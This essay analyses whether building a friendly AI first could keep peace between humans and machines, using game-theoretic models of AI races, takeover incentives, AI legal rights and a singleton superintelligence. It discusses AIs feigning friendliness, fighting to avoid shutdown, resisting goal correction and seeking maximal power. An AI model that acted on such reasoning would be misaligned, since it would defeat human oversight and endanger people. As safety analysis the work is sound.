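# Building a Friendly AI First: Whether It Can Make Peace Between Humans and Machines Stable

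## The strategy and what a stable peace would require

One proposal for preventing an AI catastrophe is for a careful group to build an advanced AI that is on humanity's side, or at least under its builders' control, before anyone builds one that is neither. The group would then use its AI to stop or contain dangerous ones. The idea is older than the present AI industry. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is an early statement of it, written for the Singularity Institute, a small research group in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

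### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, because the economic and military rewards are large and many groups are trying.
2. An advanced AI with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
3. A worldwide ban would be hard to enforce.
4. So the most careful builders should get there first, with a friendly or controllable AI.
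5. They should then use it to prevent dangerous AIs, or to contain them.

An AI could be dangerous without malice, because people need scarce resources, such as energy, to survive, and the AI may have other uses for those resources. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) argues that an AI with almost any final goal, even solving a problem in pure mathematics, would have reason to take them and would correctly expect people to resist.

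Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that locking the first such AI away would require people to outwit something smarter than they are, and that even perfect confinement would only delay the problem. If one team has built and confined a superhuman AI, other teams are probably close behind, and they may be less careful. One careful team is therefore not enough to make the world safe, which is why the argument needs its last step.

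The strategy depends on the claim that a ban would be hard to enforce, because otherwise careful people would have little reason to build a friendly AI at all. Yudkowsky and colleagues defended this claim in one sentence, saying that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. They also thought of AI as mainly a software problem, which would leave inspectors little to count. That view no longer fits the strongest systems, which require enormous computations on specialised chips made by only a handful of companies. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues from this fact that a ban could be enforced. Governments could cap the computation used to train and run AI, and check compliance through the chip supply chain, but Aguirre thinks they lack the political will. A ban may therefore still be hard to enforce, but for political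 reasons that could change rather than technical ones.

The 2010 paper also gives little detail on the last step. It mentions curing diseases and averting nuclear war as things a friendly AI could help with, but doesn't explain what that AI would do about the next laboratory's AI. Yudkowsky's fuller plan fills this gap with a single superintelligence that prevents all others. The paper does warn that an AI arms race might be won by whichever competitor is most willing to trade safety for speed. This is the main objection to the strategy, and it appears about a page after the strategy itself.

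### The terms

A *friendly AI* is an advanced AI whose goals reliably favour human interests, even when nobody can correct it. A *controllable AI* follows its operators' orders and lets them correct it or switch it off, whatever its own goals. Suppose an AI runs a national power grid and its operators order it to cut off a province as punishment for how its people voted. A controllable AI would cut the power, while a friendly AI would refuse. If the operators lost access to the system, the friendly AI would keep serving the public, but nobody could predict what the controllable AI would do, because its good behaviour depended on that access.

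A friendly AI also has to stay friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues asked for benevolent motives that remain stable while an AI rewrites itself, perhaps through a million changes to its own code. They give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI with the right goals would protect those goals in the same way.

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its builders did not intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A misaligned AI is *hostile* only if its goals lead it to act against humans, and this robot's did not. But a capable misaligned AI might imitate a friendly one until it was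 strong enough to stop pretending, so a builder who finishes first may not know whether its AI is friendly.

*Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

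A *lead* is the time by which one builder is ahead of the next. A company that reaches in January what its nearest rival reaches in July has a six-month lead, so it can spend five months on safety tests and still finish first. If its lead were two weeks, the same tests would let the rival finish first. A *race* is a competition in which each builder gives up safety for speed because it fears another will finish first.

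A *decisive strategic advantage* is a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. A lead in AI does not automatically produce one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions for a military advantage of this kind. The jump in capability must be sudden, since a gradual one gives rivals time to keep up or interfere, and it must defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would allow complete domination of the losers. This matters because a builder without such an advantage can defend itself and bargain, but cannot forbid a nuclear power from building its own AI.

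### Two games that look alike

An arrangement is *stable* if no party can gain by breaking it alone and it survives moderate shocks. Game theorists call the first condition a Nash equilibrium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. There can be more than one stable outcome, and a stable outcome need not be the one everybody likes best.

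Now take two builders, A and B, who can each hold back or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 10. Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) gives the general order, from best to worst, as cheating (here, racing) alone, mutual cooperation, mutual cheating, and cooperating alone.

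Changing a single payoff, what a builder gets by racing alone, produces a *trust dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still prefers to race if B races. It is stable for both to hold back, and also for both to race.

The numbers in this second table come from Katzke and Futerman, who think it describes the contest between the United States and China over superintelligence. (Their printed version makes sense only with the column player's payoff first; the table here puts the row player's first.) They give a lone winner only 2 because it would have to avoid a war with its rival, keep control of its own AI, and then survive the concentration of power at home. They also show how a state that fears all this might race anyway. For example, American leaders might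 see a 10% chance of losing control if they build, and a 20% chance that China builds if they do not. If they regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build. They would stop if they could bring the chance of China building below 10%.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is greater than one in nine. This threshold is low because racing alone pays only 2. If it paid 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but A would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. This is formally correct, since mutual restraint is still a Nash equilibrium, but in practice a mild preference makes the peace fragile. A moderate shock, such as one false rumour of a secret training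 run, could lower confidence from 60% to 40% and set both sides racing.

The two games call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, inspection can be enough, because A has no reason to race once it can see that B is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by racing even if B holds back, so inspection alone doesn't help and only a commitment that changes the payoffs will. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment between states could do that when survival is at stake. The old claim that bans are hard to enforce therefore rests largely on the assumption that the builders are in a prisoner's dilemma. Formal race models differ on this point, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that in a race already under way, even an enormous shared catastrophe may fail to deter anyone.

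### Three relations that must all hold

A lasting peace needs three relationships to hold at once: between humans and the first advanced AI, between that AI's builder and rival builders, and between the first AI and later AIs. Any one of these can fail even if the other two hold.

A stable peace would have to hold between humans and the first AI. If every serious rival joined one international project, and the project's AI could reliably block any later rival, nothing would be left to check that AI if its friendliness was an imitation. Human wariness can also damage the peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model in which peace is an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by fighting; otherwise, humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

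Rival builders can break the peace even if the AI is everything its makers hoped. Aguirre observes that each participant in the race believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power, but its rivals have no reason to agree. A state that expects someone else's data centre to produce a decisive advantage has a motive to sabotage or bomb it first, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it might gamble that a limited strike would not escalate. The AI's friendliness does not remove this motive, partly because outsiders cannot verify it and partly because the AI may be friendly only to its makers. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, those AIs would be in conflict too.

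Later AIs are the least obvious problem. Even if the first AI is friendly and every rival builder has accepted it, people will still copy, modify and replace AIs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Misaligned variants keep the share that aligned variants leave for humans, so they grow faster unless someone punishes them. They spread whenever the chance of detection, times the fraction of resources they lose when caught, is smaller than that share. For example, suppose aligned AIs leave people 20%. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs and take half of what they hold, the expected loss is 15%, and misaligned AIs spread. If monitors catch 60%, the expected loss is 30%, and misaligned AIs die out.

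If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, each AI that becomes misaligned also leaves one fewer monitor, so detection falls as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned variants disappear if they make up less than one third of the population and take over if they make up more. This result assumes that AIs which hoard resources multiply faster. It would not hold in a world with tight control over who may copy an AI, but somebody would have to maintain that control indefinitely.

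### Monopoly, balance or agreement

Peace could rest on one AI that prevents rivals from emerging, on many AIs that check one another, or on binding promises by the parties.

In its simplest form, the build-first strategy aims for peace by monopoly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. Later AIs are then no longer a threat, and rivals no longer have to agree, provided they did nothing while the monopoly was being built. The outcome then depends on who or what rules. Rendall and colleagues describe a state with a decisive advantage turning international anarchy into hierarchy, and add that a superintelligence that escaped control could become the ruler itself. If it stays controllable, its operators rule their own country as well as everyone else's.

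Peace by balance doesn't require any one party to dominate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes several misaligned superintelligences, all too strong for humans to punish, that compete for what humans produce. An AI that takes too much from its people drives them to a rival and loses future income, so it takes less. This works only while human output is worth competing for. Mohseni calculates that such competition can raise the human share no higher than what human cooperation adds to an AI's production. If people add 5%, they can get at most 5%, and that limit falls to zero once AIs can do without them.

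Humans can make agreements with one another or with the AIs. Human builders can bind one another before a superintelligence exists, for example through a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium would serve states' own interests if they feared losing control enough. For agreements with AIs, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving them legal personhood, including ownership of the computing they run on and of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AIs would have a selfish reason to keep such a contract, because it would also protect them from each other. Mohseni objects that once humans have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI could enforce the contract. Peace would then depend on the enforcer's goals, so humans would still need a friendly AI. A treaty between governments avoids this problem if they sign it early enough.

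None of this is remote in December 2026. AI does a growing share of AI research, and Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives that in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as the main reason progress has sped up so sharply since the summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January and that OpenAI has echoed its call for guardrails. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable.

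## Legal rights for AIs, and when a powerful AI would choose peace

The build-first strategy assumes that humans can live safely beside a powerful AI only if it is friendly, but friendliness may not be necessary. Countries with opposed goals often stay at peace because they would lose more from war than they could gain. A misaligned AI might reason the same way and stay at peace with humans if it had more to lose than to gain from fighting.

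### When an AI gains by fighting

Saklakov models this with one AI facing one human authority. At each time step, the AI earns a reward *r* for continuing its work. While humans are in charge, there is a probability *p* at each step that they shut it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The AI can seize control at any time. It loses *C* by doing so, but it always succeeds, and the risk of shutdown ends. The AI values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient AI.

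An AI that never seizes control can expect

r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1−p)).

An AI that seizes control at once pays *C*, misses that step's reward, and collects *r* at every later step:

−C + γr / (1 − γ).

The AI's *confrontation incentive* is the second value minus the first. Nothing in the model changes with time, so if fighting is worthwhile, the AI does best to fight immediately.

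With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI fights if *C*, the reward lost in a takeover, is less than 48.75 steps' worth. If humans would never shut it down (*p* = 0), cooperating is worth 100 and the AI never fights. The table applies the same formulas to other values.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of shutdown per step | The AI fights if takeover costs less than |
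|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | never fights |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0% | never fights |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 908 |

Patience makes the AI much more dangerous, because the losses from a takeover come first and the gains come later. A higher chance of shutdown also makes it more dangerous. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, endorse the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's related worry that trying to control an advanced AI could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. In Saklakov's model, the chance of shutdown has a strong effect. If the AI lost nothing by taking over, humans would have to keep that chance below about one in 10,000 per step to satisfy an AI with γ = 0.99.

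Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Humans do best by trusting an AI that cooperates and worst by trusting one that fights. If both sides know the AI's confrontation incentive, peace is therefore an equilibrium only if that incentive is negative. (Saklakov also rules out peace when the incentive is exactly zero. Strictly, an indifferent AI that cooperates and a human who trusts it are still in a Nash equilibrium, though not one anybody should rely on.)

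A negative incentive to fight makes peace possible but not certain. If the AI expects an attack, *p* effectively rises, and fighting may become worthwhile. Humans who wrongly believe that the AI would gain by fighting will shut it down anyway. Saklakov suggests treating an advantage of less than 5% as no advantage, since nobody could estimate these quantities exactly. By that standard, the main example gives no clear answer for an AI facing a takeover cost of 50, because it would lose only 1.25 by fighting.

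In this model, peace does not require a friendly AI. The model represents friendliness as a value of *C* larger than any possible gain, so Saklakov's theorem that an aligned AI never fights is true almost by definition. But a high practical cost of takeover or a low enough chance of shutdown would also keep the peace.

### Failed takeovers and other motives

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is the easiest assumption to relax. If a takeover instead succeeds with probability *q*, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, fighting is worth 99*q* with the main example's numbers and *C* = 0. The AI then fights only if *q* is above about 0.51.

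A protective friendly AI could therefore deter a hostile one. If it cut the hostile AI's chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 40%, the hostile AI would do better to cooperate. But the protector could make things worse if it were so good at finding misaligned AIs that their chance of being shut down rose from 1% to 10% per step. Cooperating would then be worth only 9.2 to the hostile AI, and it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 9%. If humans instead cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, that threshold would rise to 92%. A protector should therefore be much better at defeating takeovers than at threatening AIs that have not attempted one.

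Deterrence also has to last, because an AI that has a 40% chance of success today but expects a 90% chance later does best to cooperate until then.

Saklakov's theorem covers a single AI. He only conjectures that, among several AIs, one with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise the whole system, perhaps by setting off an arms race. He does not work out what the other AIs would do, and the AIs might also bargain with each other.

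The most doubtful assumption is that the AI's only reason to fight is fear of being shut down. In the model, an AI gets the same payoff after seizing control as it did before. A misaligned AI would probably do better, since it could stop working for humans and use their resources for its own goals. If it did 10% better, seizing control would be worth 108.9 − *C*, against 100 for cooperating, even if humans would never shut it down. It would then fight whenever the cost of a takeover, *C*, was less than 8.9. Promising never to shut an AI down is therefore not enough to prevent a fight if the AI also wants humans' resources.

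### Why conflict is the default

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from this struggle over resources. They are interested in "moderately powerful" AIs, which are too strong for humans to control reliably but too weak to be sure of winning a war. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals. The AI's payoff comes first:

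| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. That result depends only on how the payoffs rank, and Salib and Goldstein derive the ranking from present law. An AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner will delete or retrain the AI, and police and courts will back the owner. The owner benefits, while everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates. The AI can foresee all of this. Neither side has much use for a limited attack, because a surviving enemy could regroup.

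Threatening the AI with punishment does not help here, since it already expects deletion and has nothing further to lose.

Salib and Goldstein admit that other games are possible, including the trust dilemma. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That choice is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it gives weaker support to the claim that war will happen without one.

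### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

An obvious remedy is to forbid humans from deleting an AI or rewriting its goals. Owners could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this by changing the payoffs when humans exploit an AI that does not fight back. The AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would get only 1,000 from mutual war, so it obeys.

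This peace is very sensitive to the numbers. Suppose a lone attacker in the original game could gain only 3,999, because war is more destructive. Humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them less than 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they would no longer choose to exploit it. But an AI that is left alone gains by attacking. In this case, no version of the right produces peace, even though war has become less attractive to both sides.

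It is also hard for an AI to trust that the right will last. Whatever the right gives the AI is something humans could otherwise have taken, so they are always tempted to repeal it, especially if they think the AI is getting stronger and this is their last chance to win. An AI that expects repeal faces the same strategic situation as it would without the right.

### Making trade worth more than war

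Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them, all of which companies already have. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back unless the contract is enforceable. When a cheated party can sue, both sides do best by keeping their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue over deliberate harm stops humans from bargaining by threat.

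In their example, an honest exchange gives each side 3, and a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. Repeated trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up that advantage is a more believable sign of peaceful intentions.

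The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but this is wrong if the discount is large enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so the value of trade never reaches 5,000. It can exceed 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994 per exchange. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year at 80% or more of this year, which seems plausible. With one a month, it would have to be over 99%. The argument therefore works only if the AI is very patient or trades a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of contracts.

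They also assume that the winner of a war collects a fixed prize, whereas Saklakov's AI keeps earning after it wins. If a real AI could do that too, patience would favour whichever arrangement yielded more per step in the long run. The AI would then prefer trade only if living humans added more to its income than it could make from the resources they use.

Combining the two models, which neither paper does, shows that rights could still make cooperating worth more to an AI than a takeover. Suppose legal protection cuts the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, and trade with humans raises the AI's reward from 1 to 1.1. Cooperating is then worth 100.1, against 99 for a takeover that is free and certain to succeed. With legal protection alone, cooperating would be worth 91, and with trade alone 55, so the AI needs both to prefer cooperating.

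There is evidence that trade discourages violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. I would not put much weight on this evidence when thinking about powerful AIs, because neither group in these cases could easily replace everything the other did.

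### When humans have nothing left to sell

If AIs can do every job better than people, it is not obvious why they would keep trading with us. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if human labour has no value to AIs and the AIs have already bought whatever other resources they want. They think human labour could stay valuable for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she will still pay an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could spend its computing power on primes.

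Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips gains by hiring people, because they don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would be wasting it on human workers. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a more capable AI would end the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

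That hope seems weak to me over the long run. Making chips takes energy, materials and factory space, so an AI that could build its own chip factories would eventually want the same resources people live on. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile. People might not earn enough from it to live on, and the AI might gain more by taking their land than by trading with them. In the combined example above, if trade added only 5% to the AI's reward, cooperating would be worth 95.5, and the AI would again fight when it would lose little in a takeover.

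### Enforcing rights against a stronger party

A court can make an AI pay damages only while humans, or other AIs acting for them, are strong enough to collect. Salib and Goldstein reply that law can work without overwhelming force. Judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow the rules in force, so changing the rules changes what millions of people will do. Law also lets both sides know what to expect, which is what they most need in a trust dilemma. This is a good answer to the worry that humans would not keep their promises, but it does much less to explain why an AI that could win a war would keep its own.

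For that, they rely on the fact that war destroys resources. In their illustration, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Any settlement that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

As long as war destroys something, some peaceful bargain exists, but the largest share humans could keep shrinks towards nothing as the AI becomes more likely to win and war becomes less destructive. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and war destroyed 20% of what was at stake, it could expect 76% from war, so humans could keep at most 24% in a settlement. If it had a 99% chance and war destroyed only 1%, humans could keep about 2%. A growing AI also could not easily make a credible promise not to demand better terms later.

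Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans should work to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by going to war. An imperfect global off-switch would help, and so would a system that automatically crippled the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. They accept that neither the threat of such losses nor the benefits of trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. If the first AI considered for rights is already that strong, they write, "We are dead either way."

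### Whether rights speed the loss of human power

An AI that can own property can buy computing power, influence and weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to weak AIs, which humans can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones. They say war with AIs in between is practically assured without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They acknowledge one risk, which is that a moderately powerful AI uses its rights to become overwhelmingly powerful, and humans then lose a war they might have won earlier.

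To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to ungovernable power, even if it had hurt nobody yet. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

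Their reply depends on the claim that war is otherwise practically assured. With Saklakov's numbers, an AI with less than an even chance of winning would not fight, and humans might keep it under control for years without giving it any rights. In that case, the extra power it gained from rights would be a real drawback. Salib and Goldstein also expect humans to withdraw the rights if AIs did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover and failing. But AIs might gradually accumulate property and influence without any such event, and by the time people were alarmed, the AIs could be too rich and useful to dispossess.

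### A predator with reasons for restraint

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* does not rely on humans being able to enforce anything. In the paper, AIs that compete with each other take less from people because they fear losing them to a rival. The paper argues that even an AI with no rivals may hold back, because people who expect to lose everything they produce will produce little. A secure dictator taxes subjects rather than taking everything they have for the same reason.

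Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period from people it has ruined, and *T* what it gets each period by taxing them. With a discount factor δ, taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, let *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 5. The AI taxes if δ is at least 0.63. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 in total and taking everything is worth 145.

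In this model the impatient AI is the dangerous one, and the paper warns against deliberately building short-sighted AIs. Saklakov's model implies the opposite, because his short-sighted AI never fights. The models differ because an attack sets Saklakov's AI back at first and benefits it later, whereas it gives the taxing AI a quick gain but ruins its later income. Either could be true, depending on whether the AI can put human resources to good use once the humans are gone.

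The paper assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning that a ruined humanity leaves the AI poorer, and defends this by comparative advantage. But if the AI could run the mines and farms with robots and earn 45 a period without any people, taking everything would be worth more than taxing, however patient the AI was. A more patient AI would lose more by taxing instead.

The paper's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing barely enough to live on, so the AI would have to pay them in advance to get more. This works only if people can hold out together and the AI cannot force them to work. An AI that wanted nothing people had would be even harder to restrain. The paper suggests people could pay such an AI to limit its accidental damage, but it is unclear what they could pay with.

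Even where the argument succeeds, the peace is grim. The paper acknowledges that its rational autocrat could equally be a rational slave-owner, who provides healthcare and education if they raise output. Humanity would survive only as long as it produced at least as much as it consumed.

### Changing what an AI wants, or what it stands to gain

All of these proposals aim to make the confrontation incentive negative, which can be done in two ways. Builders can try to change what the AI wants, so that it would not value a world it had seized, or humans can change what it stands to gain, through rights, trade, deterrence and fewer shutdowns. Salib and Goldstein make much the same distinction between training AIs to want to obey the law and their own plan, which lets people sue an AI and take its money.

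Outside incentives work even on an AI whose goals nobody understands, provided it pursues those goals sensibly. They can also make up for partial success in alignment. In Saklakov's main example, neither a dislike of taking over worth 30 steps of reward nor a practical loss of 20 would stop the AI alone, but together they come to 50, just enough to keep it peaceful.

But the AI's incentive to keep the peace weakens as it gets stronger. It becomes more likely to win a war, it would lose less in winning, and people contribute a smaller part of what it earns. More trade or better defences can slow this decline, but they cannot stop it if AI capability keeps growing much faster than human capability.

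Changing what the AI wants can keep it peaceful despite that growth, but a fixed dislike of seizing control is not enough, because large enough future gains can outweigh it. A dislike worth 500 steps restrains the AI in the main example at γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.999, where the threshold is 908. The AI would have to regard a world in which it had overthrown humans as worth nothing or less for as long as that world lasted. It would then never gain by fighting, however patient or powerful it became. This standard is demanding, and the builders would also need a way to tell an AI that met it from one that was only waiting for a chance to fight.

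## One friendly superintelligence that prevents all others

The most ambitious version of the build-first strategy depends almost entirely on the AI's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, recalls that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up AI as much as possible because he assumed a superintelligence would have good values by default. A year later, he thought builders would have to create those values deliberately. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave a book-length design for such an AI and argued for building it before any other advanced technology.

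### Creating a nature instead of restraining one

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the Singularity Institute, describes the problem as "not one of dominance or even coexistence but rather creation". Dominance means suppressing a nature that the AI already has, and coexistence means bargaining with it. But an AI's builders create its nature, so the Institute wanted to build an AI that would require neither. On this view, Salib and Goldstein's contracts and property rights would come too late, because humans have already lost once their AI stops wanting to be friendly.

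The Institute illustrated the engineering problem with an AI in a car factory. If its fixed goal is to paint cars green, it will resist programmers who want to switch it to red, because it would then paint fewer cars green. The Institute's remedy was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain estimates of what its programmers had in mind. A correction would then be useful information, just as an AI that believes the sky is blue can learn that the sky looks different at night.

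This gives the AI a reason to accept correction only while it thinks the programmers know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky was content with that. Once the AI had matured, it would give its programmers' requests no more weight than anyone else's. It would be friendly but not controllable, so nobody could fix a mistake its builders had made unless the AI recognised it as one.

### Why build rather than ban

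In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on humanity to relinquish AI and other dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to relinquish anything. He argued that even if most countries banned AI research, computers would keep getting cheaper until a country outside the ban could build AI, then a small faction, and eventually a lone hacker. Anyone who thought the world could halt progress in computing, he said, should first show that it could give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He added that a ban would also drive the work out of public view and put people who cared less about friendliness in the lead.

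He was almost as sceptical of regulation. He thought legislators would probably demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered unworkable, and that no court could check the things that mattered. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code made of cleanly separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

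Delay also seemed dangerous, because more computing power makes AI easier to build, by letting brute force replace insight, but does not make friendliness easier. Yudkowsky concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was shortly after AI first became possible, while only the cleverest researchers could manage it. He also expected that even a project in a great hurry would spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little by leaving it out.

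Much of the argument depends on the estimate of how much work friendliness adds. If it adds 10% to a five-year project, a careful builder needs a six-month lead to finish ahead of an equally fast careless one. If it doubles the work, the careful builder needs a five-year lead.

The 2001 design already balanced safety against speed. If the AI made 50,000 improvements to itself without guidance, it was to stop and call its programmers so they could catch up. But Yudkowsky advised keeping such delays short compared with the gap between projects, so that a less careful project wouldn't gain a significant advantage. Formal models of AI races are attempts to measure this pressure to limit safety delays.

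Yudkowsky argued that people compare risks badly, not that building a friendly AI was safe. They may reject a policy with a known 20% risk of extinction in favor of one that has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger entirely and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. The total risk of extinction under the policy they prefer is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. This is a good reason not to pursue a ban that has almost no chance of success. But in 2001 nobody knew how hard it would be to make an AI friendly, so nobody knew whether the risk of building one was close to 20%.

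### Why the first superintelligence would win

The Institute expected an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, which makes it better at research and so able to improve itself faster. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that an AI would find the easiest improvements first, which would slow it down. They still expected a fast explosion, because there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies of the first capable AI, and because humans are possibly the dumbest species that could have built a technological civilisation, so much greater intelligence is possible.

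A six-month lead could give an AI a decisive strategic advantage or very little, depending on how fast the intelligence explosion is. Suppose an AI doubles its research ability in 12 months, doubles it again in 6, then in 3, and so on. After about 23 months, it is 32 times as capable as when it started, while a rival six months behind is less than 4 times as capable as when it started. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would never be more than about 1.4 times as capable as that rival.

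A superintelligence also needs a way to turn thought into physical power. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that understood how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, but no such machines have followed. This is some evidence that thought alone gives less physical power than he expected, though a superintelligence could do far more than predict structures.

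Yudkowsky saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to seek as much power as it could get, as fast as it could. He argued that humans tend to abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and that an AI has no such ancestry. He added that this conclusion held only if humans alone are corruptible, and that the AI would have to judge the question for itself.

### One ruler instead of many

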